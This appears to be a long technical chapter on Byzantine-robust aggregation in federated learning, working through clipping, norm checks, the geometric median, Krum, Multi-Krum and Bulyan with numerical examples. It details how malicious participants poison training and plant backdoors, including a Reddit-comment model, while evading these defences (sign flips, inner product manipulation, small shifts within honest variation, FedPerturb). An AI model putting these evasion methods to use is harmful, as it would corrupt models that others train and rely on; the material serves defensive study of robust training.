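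Mengoli and colleagues' experiments show how much p matters. They trained a digit recogniser with 27 participants, and the attackers estimated the true signs by voting among themselves. With batches of 64 examples, training failed once attackers exceeded 33% of participants. With batches of 256 it failed at 48%, but with batches of 512 it still succeeded at 48%. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern fits the theory, because larger batches make honest votes more accurate.

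Voting and clipping can also give an update the wrong sign when there are no attackers. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that equals 50 with a probability of 10% and −1 otherwise. Its average is 4.1, yet 90% of participants vote for a negative sign. In a model with only this parameter, clipping updates to a limit of 1 also makes the average negative, at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Their proof excludes such cases by assuming that the sampling error has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Their measurements for three weights of an image classifier nearly fit this assumption.

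In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) say that clipping's bias gets too little attention. They note that most convergence proofs for private training neglect it, typically by assuming that gradients have bounded norms or that clipping rarely takes effect. Their own method combines a clipping step designed with this bias in mind, a robust aggregation rule, and momentum, which is a running average of past gradients.

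The next table compares the rules when 20% of participants attack and r = 0.04. Each figure is the expected progress along g divided by the same rule's expected progress without attackers. The figures assume that honest updates have nearly equal norms. For the majority vote, they measure the average vote.

| Rule | Enlarge tenfold | Flip | Flip and enlarge tenfold | Add noise ten times as long as an honest update | Longest permitted vector against g |
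|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.8 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 1, with 4.7 times the random error | No limit to the harm |
| Reject above twice the typical norm | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Clip or rescale to the typical norm | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Majority vote on signs | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Rejection works best against careless attackers because it removes their updates completely. It does worse than clipping against an informed attacker here because its limit must be somewhat above the typical norm. A limit at the typical norm would make the server discard about half the honest updates.

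### Setting the limit

A fixed limit is easy to apply, but setting it requires knowing the norms of honest updates in advance, and these depend on the model, the learning rate and the stage of training. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) tested a fixed limit of 2 with 3 attackers and 10 honest participants whose data differed as much as possible. The server clipped the gradients and then applied a form of trimmed mean. Clipping helped greatly against sign flipping, but training failed completely when the attackers swapped the labels on their data.

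Allouah and colleagues also proved that clipping to any fixed C breaks a standard guarantee of robust aggregation rules, which requires the rule's error to be at most a constant times the spread of the honest updates. If every participant sends the same vector with norm 2C, the spread is zero, so the rule must return that vector exactly, but clipping halves it. This is a limited objection to clipping, since a step of half the length in the right direction is usually harmless.

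Basing the limit on the received norms avoids having to guess it. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets each round's limit to the median of the participants' norms in the previous round. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) gradually adjusts the limit until 80% of updates fall below it. The first method limits how much the model reveals about anyone's data, the second keeps norms from growing out of control, and neither is meant to stop attackers.

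The choice of percentile matters more when some participants are malicious. If 20% of participants send enormous updates, the overall median equals the 62.5th percentile of the honest norms, so it barely moves. But if more than 20% do so, the 80th percentile is one of the attackers' norms, so they can set the limit as high as they like. A limit at percentile q is safe only while the attackers' share stays below 1 − q.

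Allouah and colleagues' alternative, adaptive robust clipping, uses the number of attackers to decide how many gradients to clip. If f of the n participants are attackers, it clips the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. With 4 attackers among 20 participants, it shortens the six longest gradients to the length of the seventh. The method keeps the robustness guarantee, with a constant at most three times as large, and ensures that the combined gradient is never longer than the longest honest one.

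In practice, the method did much better than that weaker constant suggests. With one attacker among 11 participants, whose data differed extremely, two robust rules reached about 15% accuracy on handwritten digits under the worst of five attacks. Adding adaptive clipping raised their accuracy above 85%. This advantage depended on a good starting model. It vanished when the researchers multiplied the initial parameters by five, and that change also ruined training without attackers.

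### Norm limits against backdoors

Norm limits work best against boosted backdoors, because the attacker must send an update with a large norm for the backdoor to survive averaging. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2019 on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with little effect on normal accuracy, while a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little Gaussian noise to each parameter.

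The limit of 3 was enough partly because there was only one attacker. Averaged over 30 participants, its update could move the model by at most 0.1 per round. The honest participants also had correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, so their updates kept undoing the attacker's changes.

Other early experiments gave mixed results. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a limit of 10 cut a backdoor's success on small colour photographs from 90% to 26% without affecting normal accuracy. On Reddit comments, the same limit left three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that a backdoor survived clipping and noise when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Limits tight enough to stop it also seriously damaged the model's ordinary performance.

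*Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2025) studies a rule that ranks the received models by norm, discards those with the largest and smallest norms, and averages the rest. A model with a very large norm may be a scaled-up attack, and one with a very small norm may come from a participant that has too little data or has malfunctioned.

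A norm check is less sensitive when it measures the whole local model instead of the update. If a model has length 100 and an update perpendicular to it has length 1, enlarging that update tenfold raises the model's norm by only about 0.5%. Negating the whole model doesn't change its norm, although the resulting update is about 200 times as long as an honest one.

Zhang and Sikdar tested the rule on an electrical fault classifier trained by ten participants, with six, eight or all ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to mistake one type of fault for another. An existing attack, PoisonGAN, trains on artificial examples with false labels and then scales up the resulting update. It succeeded only when three of the ten participants were compromised and six took part per round, and the model then misclassified about half the targeted signals on average. In some other settings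 with three compromised participants, the attack failed to cause the intended error but still lowered accuracy on the remaining fault types, in one case to 83%.

The two researchers then designed an attack to evade their own rule. It omits the enlargement and, during malicious training, penalizes any difference between the malicious model's norm and that of a normally trained model. The malicious models passed the check more than 70% of the time in every setting, and up to 99% in one. When two participants were compromised and six took part in each round, the attack misclassified 77% of the targeted signals on average, while accuracy on everything else stayed above 99%. With only one compromised participant, the malicious model usually passed the check, but the attack still failed because the honest models outweighed it in the average.

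### Clipping, noise and trimming together

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tested clipping as part of a larger defence for banks and hospitals. The synthetic data imitated fraud detection, with about 30% of cases in the class of interest. Five of the 20 participants flipped the sign of their updates and doubled them. The defence clipped updates to a norm of 3, added Gaussian noise for privacy, and took a trimmed mean that dropped the six highest and six lowest values for each parameter. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most cases of interest without many false alarms.

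| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Clipping and noise | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean only | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Clipping, noise and trimmed mean | 0.651 | 0.119 |

A model that always gave the more common answer would have an accuracy of about 0.70, so under attack only the trimmed mean on its own produced a useful classifier. Clipping and noise together did slightly worse than no defence, and adding them to the trimmed mean lowered its accuracy by 0.116.

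Nayak did not test clipping without noise, so this result doesn't prove that clipping was useless. By the break-even formula, clipping could at best turn the doubled flips into plain flips and raise progress from 25% to 50% of normal, and only if honest updates had norms of about 3 or more. The noise probably affected the result more. It had a standard deviation of 0.6 per parameter, and a model with 24 inputs has at least 24 weights, so each participant's noise vector typically had a norm of at least 2.9, almost the largest the limit allowed for an update.

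In Nayak's algorithm, each participant also clips its own update, but a real attacker could skip this step. To enforce the limit on attackers, the server has to clip the updates itself or, if it cannot read them, require cryptographic proof of their length.

Nayak's other test varied the share of attackers, and its results fit the formula well. According to the formula, flipped updates of doubled size should stop a plain average from making progress when attackers make up a third of participants. Accuracy stayed close to normal when attackers made up less than about 20% and fell to 0.32 at 35%, where the formula gives slightly negative progress.

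## Distances between updates

A plain flip reverses an update's direction without changing its length, so a server that cannot detect it by its norm may still detect it by its distance from the other updates. To measure this distance, the server needs a reference point, but it can only estimate the honest average g from the updates it receives, some of which come from attackers.

### Distance to the mean

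The simplest estimate is the mean of all updates. A lone attacker can drag the mean far away, but its own update then lies farther from the mean than anyone else's. Two attackers can avoid this if one drags the mean to the other's update. Suppose four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for a model with one parameter, while one attacker sends −10 and another sends −1.14. The mean of the six values is −1.14. The second attacker's update is therefore at distance zero from the mean and the honest updates are 2.04 to 2.44 away, so a server that trusts the update nearest the mean would choose the second attacker's.

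Blanchard and colleagues describe this attack for any number of parameters. All but one of the attackers send remote vectors, and the last sends the resulting mean. The attack also defeats a rule that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That sum equals n times the update's squared distance from the mean, plus a constant that is the same for every update, so this rule also always selects the update closest to the mean.

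### The geometric median

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the received updates. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances instead. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which in the example above is any value between 0.9 and 1.0.

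The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the updates, so an update pulls it harder the farther away it is. The geometric median minimizes the sum of plain distances, so every update pulls it equally hard, and an attacker gains nothing by moving its update from −10 to −10,000.

Chen and colleagues use a lemma that turns this picture into a bound. If a share 1 − b of the updates lie within a distance R of some point, the geometric median lies within

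2(1 − b)/(1 − 2b) × R

of that point. The factor is 2.7 when 20% of participants attack, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%.

For honest updates scattered around g, R is roughly the typical deviation √N. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the bound for random errors. With IID data and 20% attackers, this bound limits the typical error of the geometric median to 2.7√N. At r = 0.04 that is 13 times the length of g, so the bound doesn't ensure that the model moves in the right direction.

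The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of updates, and independent deviations usually leave attackers less room. Suppose that there are many participants and that the attackers all pull directly against g. If they move the median back by a distance D, each honest update pulls it forward with a strength of about D/√(N + D²), because most of its pull is sideways. The forces balance when (1 − b)D/√(N + D²) = b, which gives

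D = b√N / √(1 − 2b)

At b = 20%, this is 0.26√N, a tenth of the bound. But at r = 0.04 it is still 1.3 times the length of g, so the median ends up near −0.3g, which reverses the direction of training. Clipping at the typical norm did about as badly against informed attackers, with a result of −0.2g.

Attackers do less harm if they only flip the signs of their own noisy updates. When the updates are mostly noise, they are all almost equally far from the centre, so the geometric median is close to the mean and training makes 60% of its normal progress.

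The server can reduce the noise by splitting the participants into groups, averaging the updates within each group and taking the geometric median of the averages, as Chen and colleagues propose. Averaging in groups of five divides N by five, but one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so grouping helps mainly when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 20 participants, four groups of five lower the bound from 2.1√N to 1.3√N. With four attackers, the server needs at least nine groups to ensure that most contain no attacker, and ten groups of two would raise the bound from 2.7√N to 4.2√N.

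Wu and colleagues have each participant reduce the random noise in its gradients before sending them. Each participant stores the latest gradient for every one of its training examples. When it draws an example again, it sends the new gradient minus the stored one, plus the average of all its stored gradients. This removes much of the noise, but storing a gradient for every example is impractical for a large network.

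No formula gives the geometric median exactly, so a server has to approximate it, and the approximation error can grow with the length of the longest vector it receives. Chen and colleagues therefore discard group averages with very large norms before approximating the median.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no central reference point. It compares each update with its nearest neighbours:

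1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Suppose one attacker joins the four honest participants from the earlier example and sends −1. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score is the sum of two squared distances.

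| Value sent | Nearest two values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.3 is equally close) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −1 (attacker) | 0.9 and 1.0 | 3.61 + 4 = 7.61 |

Krum selects 1.0. If the attacker sends −10 instead, the malicious update's score rises to 118.81 + 121, or about 240. The honest updates' scores stay the same because −10 is not among any honest update's nearest neighbours, so Krum still selects 1.0. The plain average falls from 0.66 to −1.14.

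Krum requires 2f + 2 < n for f attackers among n participants, so tolerating 2 attackers takes at least 7 participants, and 20 participants can tolerate at most 8. An attacker has only f − 1 accomplices, so at least n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours in its score must be honest, and the condition keeps that number at two or more. With 8 attackers among 19 participants, the most Krum allows, only two of an attacker's nine neighbours must be honest, and the other seven can be accomplices.

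The server's work grows as n²(d + log n). Each pair of updates requires a pass over all d parameters. Twenty participants form a manageable 190 pairs, but 1,000 participants form 499,500. A norm check on 1,000 updates needs only 1,000 passes. Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the n − f updates that lie closest together, but rejected the idea because the number of possible subsets grows too quickly. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to leave out 20 of 100 participants.

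### Multi-Krum

Krum bases each step on one participant's data, so its random error has an expected squared length of about N even when everyone is honest. Averaging the updates of all n participants reduces this to N/n. In Xie and colleagues' 2018 experiments without attackers, Krum was one of the two slowest rules to converge.

Multi-Krum selects m updates and averages them. In the original version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this until it has m updates, which multiplies the work by m. The usual version now computes the scores once and selects the m updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average, and it uses m = n − f − 2. Other researchers use m = n − f.

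With m = 4 in the example above, Multi-Krum averages the four honest values and returns 1.075. In Xie and colleagues' tests without attackers, models trained with Multi-Krum learned as fast as those trained with plain averaging.

### How far away a flipped update lies

The one-parameter example is easy because the honest values agree closely. To see what happens when they don't, write each honest update as g + eᵢ, where the random deviations eᵢ are independent. Two honest updates differ by eᵢ − eⱼ. The dot product of two independent deviations averages zero, so the expected squared distance is

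N + N = 2N

If participant j flips its update, the difference becomes (g + eᵢ) + (g + eⱼ) = 2g + eᵢ + eⱼ, and the expected squared distance is

4G + 2N

Noise contributes 2N to the squared distance in both cases, and the flip adds 4G. The squared distance from an honest update to a flipped one is therefore 1 + 2r times the squared distance between two honest updates. It is three times as large at r = 1, but only 8% larger at r = 0.04 and 2% larger at r = 0.01. As training converges, G shrinks but the sampling noise remains, so a check that easily finds flipped updates in the first rounds may miss them later.

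For Krum with 20 participants and 4 attackers, each update's score is the sum of 14 squared distances. An honest update's expected score is about 28N. Two flipped updates have an expected squared distance of 2N, the same as two honest ones, so an attacker's score includes three distances of 2N and eleven of 4G + 2N. Its expected score is 28N + 44G, which is about 6% above the honest score at r = 0.04.

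If random variation completely hides that difference, Krum picks a flipped update one time in five. Its result then averages 0.6g, the same as the plain average, but the squared length of its random error is about 20 times as large.

### Shrinking the flip

An attacker can also send −s times its honest update. The difference from an honest update is then (1 + s)g + eᵢ + seⱼ, so the expected squared distance is

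(1 + s)²G + (1 + s²)N

At s = 10 this is at least 101N, and any distance check will catch it. Below s = 1, however, shrinking the update also shrinks its noise. The attacker's update is closer to honest updates than they are to each other when the expression is less than 2N. Subtracting (1 + s²)N from both sides gives (1 + s)²G < (1 − s²)N, and dividing by (1 + s)²N gives

r < (1 − s)/(1 + s)

For a half-length flip the limit is 1/3, and for s = 0.9 it is about 0.05.

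Krum does worse than plain averaging here. With 4 attackers among 20 participants, s = 0.5 and r = 0.04, the attackers' expected scores are about 16N and the honest participants' are about 25N. Krum therefore selects an attacker's update and moves the model backwards by half a normal step on average. Plain averaging keeps 70% of normal progress because the sixteen honest updates outweigh the four half-length flipped ones. Multi-Krum with m = 16 selects all four attackers' updates and twelve honest ones, which keeps 62.5% of normal progress.

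Attackers who know g can send −sg, which contains no noise. Its expected squared distance from an honest update is (1 + s)²G + N, which is below 2N even for a full-strength flip (s = 1) when r is below 1/4. In practice, attackers can at best flip the average of the honest updates, which still contains some noise. With 16 honest participants, this noise lowers the limit on r to about 0.2. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, defeat Krum with small reversed copies of the honest average, an attack they call inner product manipulation.

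However, the flipped average is noticeably shorter than a typical honest update. Its norm is √(r/(1 + r)) times the typical honest norm, or 45% of it at r = 1/4 and 20% at r = 0.04.

### Checking norm and distance together

Suppose that the server also rejects updates that are much shorter or longer than usual. An attacker who wants to send a shrunken flip must then lengthen it, for instance by adding noise. Let the attacker's update have the honest expected squared length G + N and an average of −sg, and let its noise be independent of the honest deviations. Its expected dot product with an honest update is −sG, so the identity for squared distances gives

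(G + N) + (G + N) + 2sG = 2N + 2(1 + s)G

The update is therefore always farther from honest updates than they are from each other, with an excess of 2(1 + s)G. A plain flip has s = 1 and an excess of 4G, as before. Pure noise as long as an honest update has an excess of 2G. An attacker can no longer reduce this distance by shrinking its update.

The table gives the figures for r = 0.04, where u is the attacker's own honest update.

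| Update sent | Norm relative to an honest update | Expected squared distance from an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 1 | 2N |
| −u | 1 | 2.16N |
| −10u | 10 | 105.8N |
| −0.5u | 0.5 | 1.34N |
| −0.5u plus noise, at honest length | 1 | 2.12N |
| Noise alone, at honest length | 1 | 2.08N |
| −g | 0.2 | 1.16N |
| −5.1g, at honest length | 1 | 2.49N |

A lower limit on the norm also excludes honest participants with short updates. The server can avoid this by rescaling every update to the same length before it measures distances. Rescaling turns −0.5u back into −u and −g into −5.1g, and both then lie farther away than an honest update.

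The last row of the table is the informed attacker that reverses training under clipping. Its squared distance from honest updates is about 24% larger than normal, which makes it easier to detect than a plain flip. Yet Krum can still select it, because Krum also counts the distances between attackers. If all the attackers send the same vector of honest length, each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. Its expected score is below an honest participant's when

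(1 + s)r < (f − 1)/(n − 2f − 1)

For 4 attackers among 20, the right-hand side is 3/11, or 0.27. With s = 5.1 and r = 0.04, the left-hand side is 0.24, so Krum selects −5.1g. Checking each update's median distance to all the others would reveal the attack, since most of the others are honest. Exact duplicates are also suspicious, but attackers can disguise them by adding a little noise.

### Why real gradients are harder to judge

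These formulas give averages over many possible rounds, but the server measures distances one round at a time. A single squared distance varies less around its average when the noise is spread over more directions. If the noise is Gaussian and spread evenly over k independent directions, the squared distance between two honest updates typically varies by a fraction √(2/k) of its average. With k = 10,000 this is 1.4%, so the 8% excess from a flip at r = 0.04 stands out clearly. With k = 100 it is 14%, which hides the flip. The effective k can be small even in a network with billions of parameters, because gradient noise is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Summing distances over many rounds can average out some of the variation in distance.

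The formulas also assume that every honest participant has the same N. A smaller batch makes an honest update noisier and therefore farther from the others. At r = 0.04, an honest update from a batch only 14% smaller than everyone else's is as far from the other honest updates as a flipped update is. A distance limit strict enough to exclude the flipped update would also exclude that honest one, and could exclude honest participants with unusual data.

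Finally, attackers who see the honest updates can choose noise that is correlated with them. Suppose an attacker adds up the deviations of all 16 honest participants, scales the sum to length √N and adds it to −g. The result has the norm of an honest update, but it contains a little of every participant's deviation, which lowers its expected squared distance from each honest update to 4G + 1.5N. This is less than 2N whenever r is below 1/8, so a full-strength flip can pass both checks. However, few real attackers could see every honest update in time.

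### What Krum's guarantee requires

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's expected output F makes progress along g:

F·g ≥ (1 − sin α)G, where sin α = η√N / ||g||

The guarantee applies only if the honest updates are IID and η√N is smaller than ||g||. The factor η depends on the number of participants and attackers:

η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]

For n = 20 and f = 4, the fraction is (56 + 240)/10 = 29.6, so η² = 2 × (16 + 29.6) = 91.2 and η is about 9.5. The honest average must be more than 9.5 times as long as the typical deviation, so r must exceed 91. A system with r = 0.04 would need batches about 2,300 times as large to meet this condition. With 8 attackers, the most that Krum allows among 20 participants, η rises to 28.

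Much of this requirement comes from the proof. Even with no attackers, when Krum would always return an honest update, η is 6.3 for 20 participants. It is this large partly because the proof adds up the possible errors of all the honest candidates, while Krum selects only one. If the condition isn't met, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, but an attack may still fail.

In 2018, Xie and colleagues derived similar conditions for other rules, including the mean around the median, which averages, for each parameter, the n − f values nearest to the median.

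| Rule | Required length of g for n = 20, f = 4 | Growth of computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4√N | nd |
| Krum | 9.5√N | n²d |
| Geometric median | 10.7√N | Nearly nd, for an approximation |
| Mean around the median | 12.6√N | nd |

These conditions are a poor guide to how well the rules work. In Xie and colleagues' test with huge Gaussian noise, the geometric median and the mean around the median did best, the coordinate-wise median and Multi-Krum were slightly slower, and Krum was among the worst.

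A newer measure gives less pessimistic figures. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare a rule's worst error with the spread of the honest updates, meaning their root-mean-square distance from their average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, prove that for n = 20 and f = 4, the error is at most 2.8 times the spread for Krum and 2.1 times for Multi-Krum with m = 16, using a score that counts slightly more neighbours than the original. By this bound, Krum's output is sure to point roughly the same way as the honest average once r exceeds about 8, instead of 91.

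Bareilles and colleagues also construct a case in which Krum's error is 1.13 times the spread. Nine honest participants send 1, seven send 0, and the four attackers also send 0. Krum returns 0 because eleven participants agree on it, although the honest average is 0.56. For Multi-Krum they construct a case with an error of 1.15 times the spread, so the bounds do not show which of the two rules has the smaller worst-case error. With 16 honest participants and four attackers, no rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 times the spread.

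Krum's original guarantee also stops applying during training. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta note in *Fall of Empires* that its condition becomes less likely to hold as training converges. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem to mean that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η√N. Inside that region, attackers may use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

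## Deviations that norm and distance checks miss

Krum and the various medians aim to return a vector close to the honest average g. However, a combined update can be close to g and still move the model backwards. If F is the combined update and lies within a distance D of g, then

F·g ≥ G − D||g||

The right-hand side is positive only when D is smaller than ||g||. If g = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the vectors (7.8, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.8) both lie 6 away from it. The first has a dot product of 25 with g, the same as g with itself, so it makes as much progress along g as g does. The second has a dot product of −5 with g.

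In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta therefore proposed a different standard for robust rules: the expected inner product (dot product) of F and g must not be negative. They argued that a distance bound that depends on the sampling noise eventually exceeds ||g|| as training converges, though they did not dispute the bounds that others had proved.

In inner product manipulation, every attacker sends −ε times the average of the honest updates. The attack works against the coordinate-wise median when ε is large and against Krum when ε is small.

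### Reversed updates against the median

Suppose three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. In order, the five values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. This is only 0.2 from the honest average, much closer than the average of all five values (−1.14), but it has the wrong sign.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's theorem for the median covers the worst case, in which honest participants outnumber attackers by one. If all the attackers' values for a parameter lie below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. On average, the smallest of n − f honest values with standard deviation σ lies at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below their mean. The attackers can therefore make the expected inner product negative if every entry of g is smaller in absolute value than σ/√(n − f − 1).

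With 12 attackers among 25 participants, the limit is a cautious 0.29σ. If the noise is Gaussian, the smallest of 13 values lies about 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack works much earlier in training.

Fewer attackers are enough. If 20% of a large group attack, the median drops to the 37.5th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.32σ below their mean for Gaussian noise. At r = 0.04, with signal and noise spread evenly over the parameters, each entry of g is 0.2σ in size, so the combined update is about −0.6g. This is worse than the geometric median, which gives −0.3g at the same r and share of attackers.

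### Small reversals against Krum

Krum rejects distant vectors, so the attackers stay close to the honest ones. In Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's example, six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers, at distance zero, followed by 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum returns −0.1. If the attackers had sent −1, their scores would have been about 2.04 and Krum would have returned 0.14. The plain average of the original nine values is 0.11, about half the honest average of 0.22.

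Their theorem for Krum assumes the largest number of attackers that Krum allows, n − 2f = 3. It also requires three conditions:

- No honest update lies farther from the honest average than the length of that average.
- The attackers' vector is no longer than the smallest distance between two honest updates.
- The number of honest participants exceeds 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then selects −ε times the honest average. The last condition requires more than 20 honest participants for ε = 1, and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. The first condition means that r is roughly 1 or more, so Krum can fail even when honest participants agree fairly well, if nearly half of all participants attack.

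Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants and batches of 50 images, repeating each experiment ten times. They let the model make some progress before the attack began. With 12 attackers, the median failed at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 10. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at small ε and even at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. Its failures occurred even though the 14 honest participants were too few for the theorem to apply. By the averaging formula, a plain average would have kept about half its normal progress at ε = 0.1 with either 11 or 12 attackers.

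With median aggregation, the model also stopped learning at ε = 0, when the attackers sent only zeros. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. At ε = 0.1, the median is also usually the attackers' value.

Earlier tests had missed these failures because they used different attacks. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against very long reversed vectors, which it easily rejects. The first tests of the median in distributed training used mislabelled data, which probably puts malicious values on both sides of the honest ones.

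### Large changes to a few parameters

A distance check adds up differences over all d parameters, so it can miss a very large difference in one of them. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every parameter, so N = dσ². If an attacker sends g with one entry changed by Δ, its expected squared distance from an honest update is N + Δ². This is below the usual 2N between two honest updates as long as Δ is less than σ√d. With a million parameters, the attacker can change one of them by 1,000 standard deviations and the update will still have an ordinary norm and be no farther from honest updates than they are from each other.

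El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, described this weakness and proposed a rule called Bulyan to correct it. Bulyan combines a distance check with a check on each parameter:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to that median.

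With 20 participants and 4 attackers, the first step selects 12 updates, of which at least 8 are honest. The median of each parameter therefore lies within the range of the honest values, and the second step drops an entry 1,000 standard deviations away.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of participants being malicious, while Krum tolerates almost half. Averaging only 4 of 20 values also leaves more random error than averaging all 20. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Bulyan the same requirement as Krum for the length of g relative to the noise.

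Attackers can also make large changes to a small group of parameters. *FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reverses and enlarges less than 0.5% of the entries in an honestly trained update to an image classifier and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose those entries account for 0.5% of the update's squared length. Reversing and tripling them lengthens the update by only 2%, and its cosine similarity with the original is still 0.96. Checks on the whole update, including counts of positive and negative entries, therefore have little to detect. The attack got past three defences even when only 2% of participants were malicious. Taking the median of each parameter should work better against so few attackers, since 2% of the values can barely move the median.

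### Shifts within honest variation

Bulyan removes large deviations in single parameters. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) defeated it in *A Little Is Enough* with a small deviation in every parameter. For each parameter, all the attackers send the honest mean plus z standard deviations. If the data are IID, they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the participants they control, without seeing anyone else's updates.

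The value of z depends on how many honest participants are likely to be more extreme than the attackers. In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 participants attack. Together with 2 honest participants whose values are higher, they form a majority of 26, which places the median at the attackers' value. The researchers compute (50 − 2)/50 = 96% and set z to 1.75, the number of standard deviations above the mean below which 96% of a normal distribution lies. This is somewhat too high, because only 26 of the 50 values come from honest participants. Using (26 − 2)/26 instead gives about 1.43.

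The distance formulas show why such a shift is hard to see. The attackers' vector deviates from g by z√N in total, so its expected squared distance from an honest update is

(1 + z²)N

At z = 1, the squared distance between an attacker's update and an honest one is 2N, the same as the normal squared distance between two honest updates. The attacker's norm is also about normal. The difference appears only over multiple rounds, because honest deviations mostly cancel between rounds and the attackers' shift does not.

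### Why filtering did worse than averaging

Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, with 51 participants and a network of about a million parameters. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The table gives their results when 20% of participants were attackers. The accuracy losses must be relative, since a model at 59.6% cannot lose 66 percentage points. The second column is an estimate that assumes 10 attackers and normally distributed honest values.

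| Aggregation rule | Estimated shift of the combined update, in standard deviations | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1 | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because 41 honest updates diluted the 10 malicious ones. The other rules discarded honest updates and kept malicious ones. Krum picks the update with the lowest score. Each malicious update is identical to nine others, so its expected score is 60N, against 78N for an honest one, and Krum applies the full shift. Accuracy was 20.9% in a separate test where every participant sent the shifted values, so Krum did about as badly with 20% attackers as plain averaging would with 100%.

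The trimmed mean in these tests averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median, here 31 of 51. The attackers' values are close enough to the median to be included, which raises their share of the average from 20% to 32%. Bulyan makes this worse by filtering twice. Its first step can leave 10 attackers among 31 updates, and its second step averages only the 11 values nearest to a median that the attackers have already moved.

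As the model drifts, honest participants' updates begin to point against the drift. If the error function has a single minimum, training settles where g cancels the shift. When the combined update is off by k standard deviations in every parameter, this happens at ||g|| = k√N, or r = k². The model can improve until r falls to 0.04 under plain averaging, but under Krum it stalls at r = 1, much farther from the minimum.

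The same pattern appeared with a backdoor triggered by a small patch of bright pixels. With 24% attackers and a shift limit of 0.2 standard deviations, the backdoor worked on 7% of CIFAR-10 test images under plain averaging, but on 81% under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum.

Averaging is still no defence, because it doesn't limit the size of an update. In another test, on handwritten digits, Baruch and colleagues allowed a larger shift and gave the backdoor more weight during malicious training. The backdoor then worked every time under plain averaging.

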